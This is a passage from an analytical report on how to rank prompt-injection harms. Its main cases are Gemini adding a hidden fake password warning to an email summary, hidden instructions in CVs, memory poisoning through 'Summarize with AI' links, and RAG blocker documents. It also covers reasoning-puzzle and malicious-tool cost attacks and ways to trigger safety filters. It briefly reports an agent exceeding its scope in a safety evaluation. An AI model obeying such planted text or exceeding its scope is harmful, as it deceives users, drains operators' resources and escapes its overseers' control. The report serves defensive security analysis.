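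These rates are far above the fractions of a percent that developers report for their best models. The benchmarks mostly test text that a model should treat as data, whereas coding agents are supposed to obey AGENTS.md. The researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. That seems too generous, since an agent could ask before trusting a file from the web. Forever sells the kind of monitoring that caught the attack, so its choice of test cases may not be neutral.

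There is little evidence that injections have already led to harmful actions. Cline is a probable case with mild damage, and Forever's is a blocked attempt. Attackers can also reach developers' machines more directly. At the end of October somebody put a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on a marketplace, where it planted a backdoor. It was available for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users of the Cursor editor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Nobody has linked that attack to prompt injection. A separate problem is that agents sometimes exceed their scope without any planted text, as one did in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation described in LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026).

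### Designs that limit what planted text can do

David C prefers safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgment. He passes on a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in a discussion on X, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's email, the workplace assistant could do only what the stranger is allowed to do, so it couldn't look up colleagues. An agent that reads public issues on GitHub could do no more than a member of the public can do there, so it would have no shell access.

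*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent loses |
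|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick the wrong action from the list, if the user's request contains it | Requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email | The ability to choose a step based on what it finds |
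| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees outside text; a second model, without tools, reads it and stores the result under a label | Falsify the stored result | A planner that can react to the text |
| Code then execute | The model first writes a program, which then calls tools and models without tools | Falsify data that the program handles | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
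| Context minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal | Details of the request that the answer needs |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose the employee asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss. The model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a model with no tools format the entries, and emails the result to her boss. The program is complete before any model reads the entries, and the model that formats them can't change it. An injection hidden in an entry therefore can't add a step or change the recipient.

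The injection can still change the text of the email, for example by moving a meeting to the wrong time. The protection is also weaker when the request itself involves the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to reply to an email that happens to be malicious. The reply goes to the attacker, and the injection may get the agent to search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

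Tracking where data came from can close some of this gap. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, describes systems that label information as trusted or untrusted and track those labels from step to step. The application can then let an agent read untrusted text but refuse to pass anything derived from it to a dangerous function, such as one that makes payments.

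### Approval by a person

A company can also require the user to approve consequential actions. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would prevent many attacks with little inconvenience on a desktop computer, since the user can read a message before it goes out. Checking a message through a voice assistant would be harder.

The obvious objection is that people will approve the prompts without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share this worry and cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices that people find annoying and stop reading. They don't measure how often people approve a harmful request from an agent, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But it is hard to stay vigilant if, for example, only one request in a thousand is malicious.

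An attentive user can miss an attack too. Someone who isn't a programmer can't judge most shell commands. A manipulated coding agent may avoid asking permission to install a package by referring to the package in its code, leaving the developer to install it when the program fails to run. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity's attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as a payment to a new account. It is a poor main defence for an agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour. Restricting the agent's tools first would leave fewer requests to approve, and people would have more reason to read them.

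### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

Strict limits on an agent may remove the abilities that made it useful. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that has to follow a fixed plan can fail because of an ordinary error, such as a missing software package. *ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, argues that CaMeL and similar systems restrict an agent's tools early, which may block steps it legitimately needs later if it has to adapt to what it finds.

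How much usefulness an agent loses under a safer design depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because the content of a message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A coding agent would lose much more under their safest design, which would let it see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters, and without explanations or examples. Programmers probably wouldn't want such an agent, since few would want to work under those limits themselves.

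The objection is therefore strongest for coding agents, which can also do some of the most serious damage. But some of their dangerous permissions are unnecessary. Khan recommended that Cline limit its issue agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, which would have been enough to answer bug reports. Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. When a programmer does need an agent that runs strangers' code, no design yet removes the risk without removing much of the benefit, so there is a good case for ranking unauthorized actions first.

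### Applications with few tools or none

Many applications can't act, so for them unauthorized actions count for zero under the worst-case rule. The customer-service bot in one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies has tools, but an injection can't do much with them if the bot can only choose from a list of safe actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order.

Even when an assistant has tools, the rule that supports ranking unauthorized actions first can put disclosure above them. Suppose a hospital's assistant can search every patient's records, send messages outside the hospital and book meeting rooms. An attacker with direct access to those tools could cause some inconvenience with the room bookings, but could also publish thousands of medical histories.

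## The case for giving more weight to the deception of users

An injection can mislead a user even if the application has no tools and no private data. The attacker only needs a way to influence what the model reads and a user who trusts the answer. For example, if a program only summarises web pages, a paragraph planted in one of them can make the summary false.

The defences that work best against the other harms do little to protect users from deception. Blocking outward channels keeps data inside a company, but it doesn't stop a false answer from reaching the user. A company can take away an assistant's permission to delete files, but not its permission to answer questions. CaMeL has the same weakness, since a planted calendar entry can still change what an email says.

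David C's worst-case rule also doesn't cover this harm, because a summariser has no tools for an attacker to use. A team could extend the rule by imagining that the attacker writes the answers, then asking what a reader who believed one might do.

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023, through attacks on Bing Chat, that prompt injection could be used to deceive users, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more relevant to current products.

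### A false security warning in Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to Mozilla's 0DIN programme. The attack targets Gemini's email summaries in Google Workspace. The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds a passage in white text at font size zero, which the recipient cannot see. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the message's raw code, including the hidden passage. In the demonstration, the passage contained a fake administrator's instruction to end the summary with a phone number to call and a warning that the user's Gmail password was compromised. Gemini added the warning word for word.

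The warning would look like spam in the body of a stranger's email, but in the summary it appears in Google's own interface, beneath an accurate account of the message. The email also contains no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch. If the user calls the number, the attacker can ask for her password.

0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each victim would have to act on the warning. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped this attack because it used a phone number.

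Criminals have since tried related methods. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found a malicious website that used injected text to promote a phishing site imitating a well-known betting platform. It also found an attempt to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Neither attempt shows that anyone lost money.

### Slanted answers and missing facts

A false warning tells the user to do something, which may make her suspicious. An injection can also change what she believes without asking her to act, by making the model praise a product, favour one source or leave out a fact. Omissions are especially hard to notice because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, users tend to see only an agent's final response.

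Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* gives the example of a finance analyst who receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site. The link ends with instructions, and the summarising tool puts the whole link into the model's prompt. The analyst gets a misleading summary that looks as reliable as any other.

Promotion is far more common than data theft among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. They counted 1,521 injections meant to improve someone's reputation, on 139 hosts, and 13 meant to extract data, on ten hosts. Among the reputation injections, 1,040 promoted content or products, 542 demanded that the model cite a page as a source, and 502 demanded a positive review (some did more than one). This is some of the best evidence for giving deception more weight, but the counts exaggerate the difference,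 because all 542 citation demands came from two hosts and a data thief has less reason than an advertiser to put an attack on a public page.

A few planted words can end up in the reports of tools that search the web. For *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), researchers added about 13 words to search results from sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit. When they altered one page per group of queries, a system called Co-STORM included the planted content in its output for 30.7% of queries. Co-STORM found the altered page in only 60.6% of searches, so the content reached the output about half the time that the page was found. The researchers altered the search results rather than the live pages, where a moderator might have deleted the text.

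### CVs that influence their own score

When a company uses a model to score documents, the people who write them have a reason to manipulate the score. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank it highly. The recruiter sees only the ranked list, and the harm falls partly on better candidates who end up lower down. If the software rejects low-ranked applicants without human review, the case is closer to unauthorized action because nobody is deceived.

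Estimates of how many applicants do this vary widely:

- Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that Duke University and its partners found hidden instructions in at least 1% of about 200,000 CVs from a hiring platform.
- The Star (2025) reports that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI.
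- Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 US job seekers, and 41% said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters.

The figures probably differ partly because they use different definitions. Applicants were hiding keywords such as "communication" in their CVs before they began writing instructions to chatbots, and ManpowerGroup's figure may include both. The survey relies on self-reports and on how respondents understood the question. Even the Duke figure, the most conservative of the three, means that a recruiter with 500 applications should expect about five with hidden instructions.

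These figures count attempts, some of which may fail because the model ignores the instruction. Even so, they are unusual in prompt injection research because they show ordinary people regularly using the technique against working systems. The applicants need no technical skill and gain directly if the trick works.

### Instructions saved to memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and add them to the context window in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were planting promotional instructions in these memories. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that links to an AI assistant, with a prompt written into the web address. When the user clicks the button, the assistant opens and processes the prompt, which contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant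 saves that instruction, it can favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

This method bypasses the labels that separate trusted text from untrusted text. The company writes the prompt, but it arrives as the user's own request, and the saved memory later looks like one of the user's preferences.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The industries included health and financial services, where biased advice could harm users. All 31 companies were real businesses, and some had probably used ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a software package that adds these buttons to a website. The makers of such tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

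Microsoft's count shows that companies are trying this, but not how many users clicked or how many memories changed. The prompts worked better on some assistants than others, but Microsoft gives no success rates. It says it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own Copilot. However, Microsoft looked only at links in email, so it would have missed many buttons that appear only on websites.

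*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that the application supplies a saved memory as trusted context, so the bias affects every request that recalls it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), planted memories had less effect when the assistant already held a history of normal conversations, because the application had more memories to choose from. But they still worked, and in three of the memory systems the poisoning also seemed to make the assistant worse at recalling the genuine history.

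### Whether people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when somebody has manipulated their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. The researchers manipulated the agent in all nine tasks, using indirect prompt injection in five. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

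Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly described the attack. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the task. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. In a survey before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often check an AI's work.

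These percentages are less certain than they look. The paper gives the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 people in the method description, but as 183, 60 and 60 in the results. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the lower rates may be per task rather than per person. No participants used an honest agent for comparison, so it is hard to know how many would have reported something odd anyway. Some tasks involved leaked data rather than a misleading answer. But even if the true rate were 28%, most people would have missed the manipulation.

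Two larger experiments studied manipulation by a chatbot's operator, who puts the instruction in the system prompt. They show how a manipulated model can affect a reader, though they don't test whether an injection gets through. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so people choosing at random would take a promoted book 20% of the time.

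| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Score for identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

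Listing a book first made little difference, whereas persuasion by the chatbot had a large effect. Hiding the persuasion cut the gain over random choice by about half but made the promotion much harder to detect. An attacker who wants a planted recommendation to last would probably accept the smaller gain.

### What the controls achieve

Developers can show the sources of an answer, mark text that came from outside, restrict links and let users review saved memories. Evidence on how well these controls work is limited, and some of it is discouraging.

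Showing sources helps readers who open them, but the attacker may control the source, as with web pages that contain injected instructions to cite them. In the EchoLeak attack, instructions in the email kept Copilot from citing it. A list of sources also doesn't show which facts the model left out.

Figueroa suggests removing invisible text before the model reads an email and visually separating quoted material from the assistant's own words. Removing the text would have stopped the Gemini attack, but it wouldn't stop an injection written in visible text. He also proposes scanning summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. That could catch the false warning, though a summary of a genuine email from a bank might contain all three. He doesn't measure how well any of these measures work.

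A label alone may change very little. In the book experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. More specific warnings did better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out manipulative tactics and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no such warnings.

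The interface in that study looks for tactics such as flattery and false urgency, but a summary that omits a contract deadline uses neither. The interrupting alerts that Li and colleagues tested have a similar limitation, since a real product would have to recognise an answer as suspicious before it could warn anyone. Participants in their study who missed the attack also often said the warnings had increased their trust in the agent.

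Users can protect themselves to some extent by how they word their requests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short prompts that users could add when an operator had nudged a chatbot towards sponsored products. The most effective one, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models. It might help less against a planted instruction that tells the model how to fill in the table.

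For planted memories, Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant has saved and delete anything they don't recognise, but it doesn't say how often this works. Finding the list in Copilot takes six steps through the settings, and an entry naming a trusted source for financial news could easily pass for something the user once asked for. It might be better for the assistant to ask before saving anything from a prompt that arrived through a link, so that the user sees the instruction while she still remembers the button. Security teams can also search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", though this will only work until the companies change their wording.

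### Whether the reader can check the answer

The obvious objection is that a deceived user still has to act, and she can check the answer first. She can't do that when a tool call runs without her knowledge. Someone who sees the Gemini warning can ignore the phone number and look at her account settings, and an accounts department can call a supplier before paying into a new account.

But people use summaries to avoid reading the original, so checking every line would remove the benefit. The experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that people who say they check still miss a lot. Interruptions helped most when checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert, while in a travel booking task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Checking is therefore a good defence for a few high-stakes claims that somebody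 can verify quickly, such as a supplier's bank details, but a poor one for a recommendation based on 40 sources.

### Whether the losses are too small to matter

A sceptic could also say that most deceptions do very little harm, and the book experiment supports this. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most people who had wanted the book still wanted it.

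Small losses can add up, because one text can reach many people. Suppose an attacker sends the false password warning to a million people, 5% of them ask for a summary, the injection works 1% of the time, and 10% of those who see the warning call the number. The attacker gets

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 50 calls.

These rates are invented, but they show why a low success rate protects any one user better than it protects users as a group. If an injection plants a memory in the assistant, one success can also affect many later answers to the same person.

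The size of a loss also depends on the decision. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a company signs a contract worth millions on the advice of its finance director's AI assistant, which has a planted preference for one cloud provider. A company would normally compare several bids before spending so much, but a false invoice or a distorted medical summary could do serious harm with fewer people checking. Still, there is much less evidence of large losses from deception than of attempts to promote a business, which is a good reason not to rank deception first everywhere.

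### Telling manipulation from error and marketing

Users can find it hard to distinguish manipulation from ordinary variation in a chatbot's answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 chatbot answers to questions about products and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. A user who gets one strange recommendation therefore can't conclude much from it.

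Suppose a normal assistant recommends a product in 30% of its answers and a manipulated one does so in 50%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 93 answers from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A company could run this test, but a customer who asks only once would have too few answers to detect the difference.

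Despite this uncertainty, deception by injection differs from the mistakes models already make because a planted bias consistently favours one seller, whereas random errors don't. An attacker can also target the answers where a false belief is most profitable. A sceptic can still argue that the deception is no worse, and OWASP's incident data can't settle the matter because its misinformation category combines injected deception with ordinary mistakes. Because this deception is hard to detect, there is reason to distrust low incident counts, but that difficulty doesn't show that the true number is high.

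Marketing is a harder case. A web page that calls its own product the best is advertising, even if a model repeats the claim. The "Summarize with AI" buttons go further because they change what the assistant stores about the user without telling her, and Microsoft compares them to adware (software that installs itself to show advertisements). Forum posts written to influence research tools fall between the two, and may contain no instruction at all. A security team can act on the clearer cases without settling where advertising ends. It can search saved memories, links and invisible text for planted instructions instead of trying to infer them from the assistant's answers.

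## The case for giving more weight to lost service and runaway cost

An injection can also make an application refuse to answer, slow down, or use so much computing power that the company can't afford to run it. These failures can harm the company even if no file is leaked, no record is changed and no reader is misled.

An attacker can add a paragraph to a web page for almost nothing, but the operator of every application that reads the page pays to process it, and the text may make the model produce thousands of extra tokens each time. An agent can multiply the cost because it may call the model many times for one request. The damage can also last, since a planted document or false memory keeps working until somebody finds and deletes it. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth on OWASP's 2026 list, but experiments are better evidence of what a deliberate attack can do.

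### A document that blocks an answer

Many workplace assistants answer questions from a collection of documents, a design that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one added document can stop such a system from answering a particular question. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds a "blocker" document to a collection that accepts outside text, such as customer reviews.
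2. The document begins with the question the attacker wants to block, so the application ranks it as highly relevant.
3. The rest of the document pushes the model towards a refusal. It can be a plain instruction or a string of odd words that the attacker has found by trial and error.
4. When someone asks the question, the model receives the blocker along with several genuine documents. It replies that it lacks the information, or that answering would be unsafe.

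The researchers tested this on six small open models, with 100 questions from each of two large document collections. The trial-and-error text blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before, depending on the model and set-up. A plain instruction blocked up to 90% in some set-ups and far fewer in others. The application almost always retrieved the blocker for its target question and never for any other, so the rest of the service worked normally.

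Those models are now old, and the attack was already much weaker against the larger models of 2024. Blockers made for the small models stopped at most 13% of answers from eight larger ones. Blockers tuned directly against GPT-4o stopped it from answering one question in ten. The experiment is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

Shafran and colleagues' results also suggest that some safety training makes this attack easier. Of three similar-sized models, the one that a safety benchmark rated most trustworthy was the easiest to block. They think this is because the attack exploits a model's reluctance to give unsafe answers, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

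### Text that makes a model reason for longer

A reasoning model generates intermediate text before its answer. Users often can't see this text, but the developer pays for it by the token. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) increased the amount of reasoning by hiding a puzzle in a source the application would read.

The most effective puzzles had many small steps that a model could check as it went. Sudokus used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, compared with 8,923 for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The planted text also has to give the model a reason to solve the puzzle. In one version, the result determined whether the word "true" should appear in the answer. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

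Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the largest increases, from 570 to 7,150 reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions (13 times as many) and from 160 to 7,440 on another (46 times). The attack added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the second multiple is larger mainly because those questions normally need so little reasoning. The attack did not reduce o1's accuracy on either set.

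A 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models and coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but these counts include the reasoning a model would do without an attack, so part of the rise could come from newer models reasoning longer in general.

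To attack the coding agents, the researchers planted puzzles in project files and in "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task. A poisoned skill file increased reasoning tokens about 13-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6, but only 2.8-fold in Claude Code. Claude Code's other output rose more than fourfold, partly because it wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle. All the finished software still passed its tests.

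### What the extra tokens cost

If a share *f* of requests becomes *m* times as expensive, the total bill rises by

*f* × (*m* − 1).

Kumar and colleagues tuned an attack for o1 and measured about an 18-fold increase in reasoning tokens. If 2% of requests cost 18 times as much as usual, the total bill would rise by 0.02 × 17 = 0.34, or 34%. A company that normally spends $100,000 a month would pay $134,000.

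This example assumes that reasoning makes up nearly the whole bill. A company also pays for the text the model reads, and the attack hardly changes that cost. The next table estimates the full cost of a request from the token counts for o1, assuming that an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token, the ratio in the GPT-5.5 Pro prices quoted in the paper.

| | Questions with long source texts | Questions with short source texts |
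|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, normal and attacked | 7,270 and 7,600 | 160 and 490 |
| Reasoning and answer tokens, normal and attacked | 640 and 7,220 | 190 and 7,480 |
| Increase in reasoning tokens | 13 times | 46 times |
| Increase in the cost of the request | About 4 times | About 34 times |
| Rise in the bill if attacks reach 2% of requests | 6% | 65% |

The bill rises by a smaller proportion for an application that reads long documents, because reading already accounts for much of its cost. The user may pay nothing extra, since many chatbots are free or charge a flat subscription. In those cases, the company running the service bears the cost.

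### Agents that keep going

An agent can also waste money by taking too many steps. In a simple loop attack, the agent reads an instruction to repeat its last action and does so until it reaches its step limit. By then it may have no steps left for the user's task.

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated agents with 144 tasks. The failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4. But the researchers had put the instruction in the user's own request. It succeeded only 20% of the time when they planted it in an email to a working mail agent, and never when they planted it in a data file for a spreadsheet agent. A record of an earlier attack in the agent's memory had no effect on later tasks. This is fairly weak evidence that a stranger could trap someone else's agent in 2024.

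*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that uses a malicious tool, made by altering the text that a tool server sends to an agent. When the agent calls the tool, the server withholds the result and replies that the agent has completed one stage of several. To continue, the agent has to call again and include a long, useless list. If the list is incomplete, the server requests it again. After the last stage, the server returns the genuine result, and the agent completes the user's task.

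Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack multiplied output tokens by 66 to 658. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens per request to 57,255. Llama 3.3 still completed 96.2% of the tasks in one set, compared with 98.1% with a benign tool, so checking the final answers would have revealed very little.

These multiples are so high partly because the original tasks were tiny, each needing a single tool. The attacker also has to control a tool that the agent uses, which is harder than sending an email. But whenever a company connects its agents to an outside tool, it risks connecting them to one that an attacker controls.

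### Safety filters that block legitimate requests

Many applications use a separate model to check each request and reject unsafe ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made such a filter reject harmless requests. They started with text that the filter classified as unsafe, then repeatedly shortened and altered it, keeping versions that looked harmless to a person but still triggered the filter. They inserted the result into the template that a user's software wraps around every request. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter from Meta, block over 97% of requests.

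To do this to someone else, an attacker would need to change that person's template, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or persuading her to download a malicious template. An attacker who can already change files on her computer may have more damaging options. A planted document could have a similar effect if an application checks retrieved text and the request together and rejects both, but the experiment altered templates instead.

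Attackers can also greatly slow down filters that reason before deciding. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text planted in material an agent reads could make these filters produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens. The agent can't safely act until the filter finishes.

### Why a limit on requests is not enough

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises companies to limit how many requests a single source can make in a given time. This stops one person from flooding a service. It also makes it harder to develop a blocker document by trial and error, since Shafran and colleagues needed roughly 5,000 queries to produce an average one (160 rounds with 32 variants each).

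Once an attacker has planted malicious text, the expensive requests come from ordinary users. If 200 of a service's 10,000 daily requests retrieve a poisoned page, the total number of requests doesn't change. Nobody has exceeded a quota, and a stricter quota would mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

A cap on the length of each response doesn't solve the problem either. If each response can contain *M* tokens and the agent can produce *n* responses, one request can use up to *n* × *M* tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues capped each response at 16,384 tokens, yet Llama 3.3 averaged 81,830 tokens per request on one set of tasks, about five times the cap.

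| Limit | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per user | Flooding by one person | Planted text that reaches many users |
| Tokens per response | One very long output | Many outputs within one task |
| Tool calls per task | Endless loops | A few calls with very long outputs |
| Tokens or money per task | The cost of one task | Many tasks that each stay just under the limit |
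| Time per task | How long a user waits | Expensive work that runs in parallel |
| Total spending per day | The bill | The outage that follows when spending reaches the limit |

Capping the cost of each whole task limits the bill most effectively. In the earlier example, if the application stopped any task that reached three times the normal cost, the attack could raise the bill by at most 0.02 × 2 = 4%, instead of 34%. But the cap would also stop some difficult legitimate tasks.

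A daily spending cap is a useful last resort, but it can turn a cost attack into an outage. Suppose a company normally spends $900 a day and sets a cap of $1,000. If an attack raised its costs by 34%, the company would reach the cap after about 20 hours, and the service would be down for the last four hours of the day.

Rehberger recommends limiting the tokens and running time of each query and checking for tools that call themselves repeatedly. Developers also have to apply these limits to every path an agent can take. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that step limits, retry limits and timeouts may be missing, disabled or only partly applied. For example, an agent might be allowed 20 steps while a tool it calls can retry without limit. A single budget covering the agent, its tools and any agents it starts would avoid this gap. The paper focuses on loops visible in an application's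 source code, which developers can look for before release.

Loop detection can stop an agent before it uses up its budget. The simplest version compares recent tool calls and interrupts the agent when it repeats the same call with the same input. This version would probably miss the malicious tool server, because each call gives a new stage number and looks like progress. A detector could also compare a task's token use with that of similar past tasks. A lookup that normally takes 87 tokens would stand out long before it reached 57,000.

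A token limit on a safety filter involves a harder choice, because when the check runs out of tokens, the application can either let the action through unchecked or refuse it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker benefits either way, by getting past the filter or by denying service to legitimate users. Refusal is usually better for a dangerous action such as a payment, but a company could let the agent continue with harmless steps.

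### Finding and removing the planted text

Caps limit the damage from each request, but the planted text will keep affecting new requests until somebody removes it. An application can record which documents it retrieved for each request, so staff can look for one that keeps appearing when the model refuses or costs rise. They can then rerun a question without that document. If the model then answers normally, they should delete the document from the collection, along with any copies in the search index, and stop whoever added it from doing so again.

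Some planted text is easy to detect automatically. The trial-and-error blockers were worded so unnaturally that their perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, averaged 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. A plain instruction to refuse reads like normal language, so the same test may not catch it. Rewording each question before searching also reduced the blockers' success rate to 16% or less, but it required extra processing and left the system unable to answer some questions it could answer before.

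The puzzles are harder to filter out. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, three commercial and open filters failed to flag them. Rewriting the retrieved text removed most of the extra reasoning, but the model also answered fewer questions correctly. When an attacker mixed the puzzle with facts the answer depended on, a filter that removed the puzzle could also remove those facts.

### Whether outages are easy to notice and repair

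The main argument for ranking this harm below the others is that people notice when a service stops, and the company can restart it. The argument often holds for a workplace assistant. If the assistant refuses to summarise the morning's mail, the employee can read it herself, and the company loses some time but no confidential information.

The argument is weaker for attacks that don't stop the whole service. A blocker affects one question, and "I don't know" is a common enough reply that the user may not report it. An agent that answers correctly but uses 13 times the normal number of reasoning tokens may go unnoticed until the bill arrives, and fixing it then won't recover the money.

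Some services also can't wait for a repair. An emergency call centre might use a model to sort incoming messages by urgency, and a hospital might use one to find a patient's allergies before treatment. A delay of a few minutes could cause harm that no later fix would undo. Zhang, Xiong and Mao say that blocked requests could endanger public health, but they don't measure this danger. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on robots that process images and text together, in which written text in a robot's surroundings slows its responses. A moving robot that responds slowly could be dangerous even if its response is correct.

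Security monitoring is a particularly bad case because the attacker can influence what the system reads. Suppose a model reviews 300 security alerts an hour, one at a time, and spends ten seconds on each, so it is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If an intruder gets text into 2% of the alerts and those take 18 times as long, each hour's alerts need 67 minutes of work. The backlog grows by seven minutes every hour, and after eight hours the model is almost an hour behind, which may be all the time the intruder needs.

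These services need a fallback that doesn't depend on the model, such as passing an alert to a person if the model takes more than 30 seconds to process it. Even an emergency service might lose little from an attack if it has a good fallback. A security team has good reason to rank loss of availability above data disclosure for any such system that lacks one.

### What an attacker gains

An outage is harder to profit from than stolen data or a forged payment. Raising a stranger's computing bill earns the attacker nothing directly, which is probably one reason most people focus more on the other harms.

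An attacker can gain more by blocking a particular answer. Shafran and colleagues give the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries and an employee who wants to hide complaints from customers. A refusal has an advantage over a lie here because it contains no false statement to check. Some website owners also have a reason to waste the resources of AI systems that read their pages without permission. Google's search of the public web found one site that tried to do this.

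Evidence of serious damage is still scarce. The figures above come from researchers' tests, many on models that companies have since replaced, and Rehberger's attempt to trap ChatGPT in a loop failed. Some real attacks may be missing from the record because a company that finds a stuck agent or a large bill will usually suspect a bug. The number of researchers looking for such flaws also depends partly on how much vendors pay for reports of them.

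For most office assistants, it is reasonable to rank lost service and runaway cost below disclosure and unauthorized actions, because cases are scarce and limits are easy to set. The limits are still worth having because agents also fail without an attacker.

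## How published severity scales and bug bounties rank the harms

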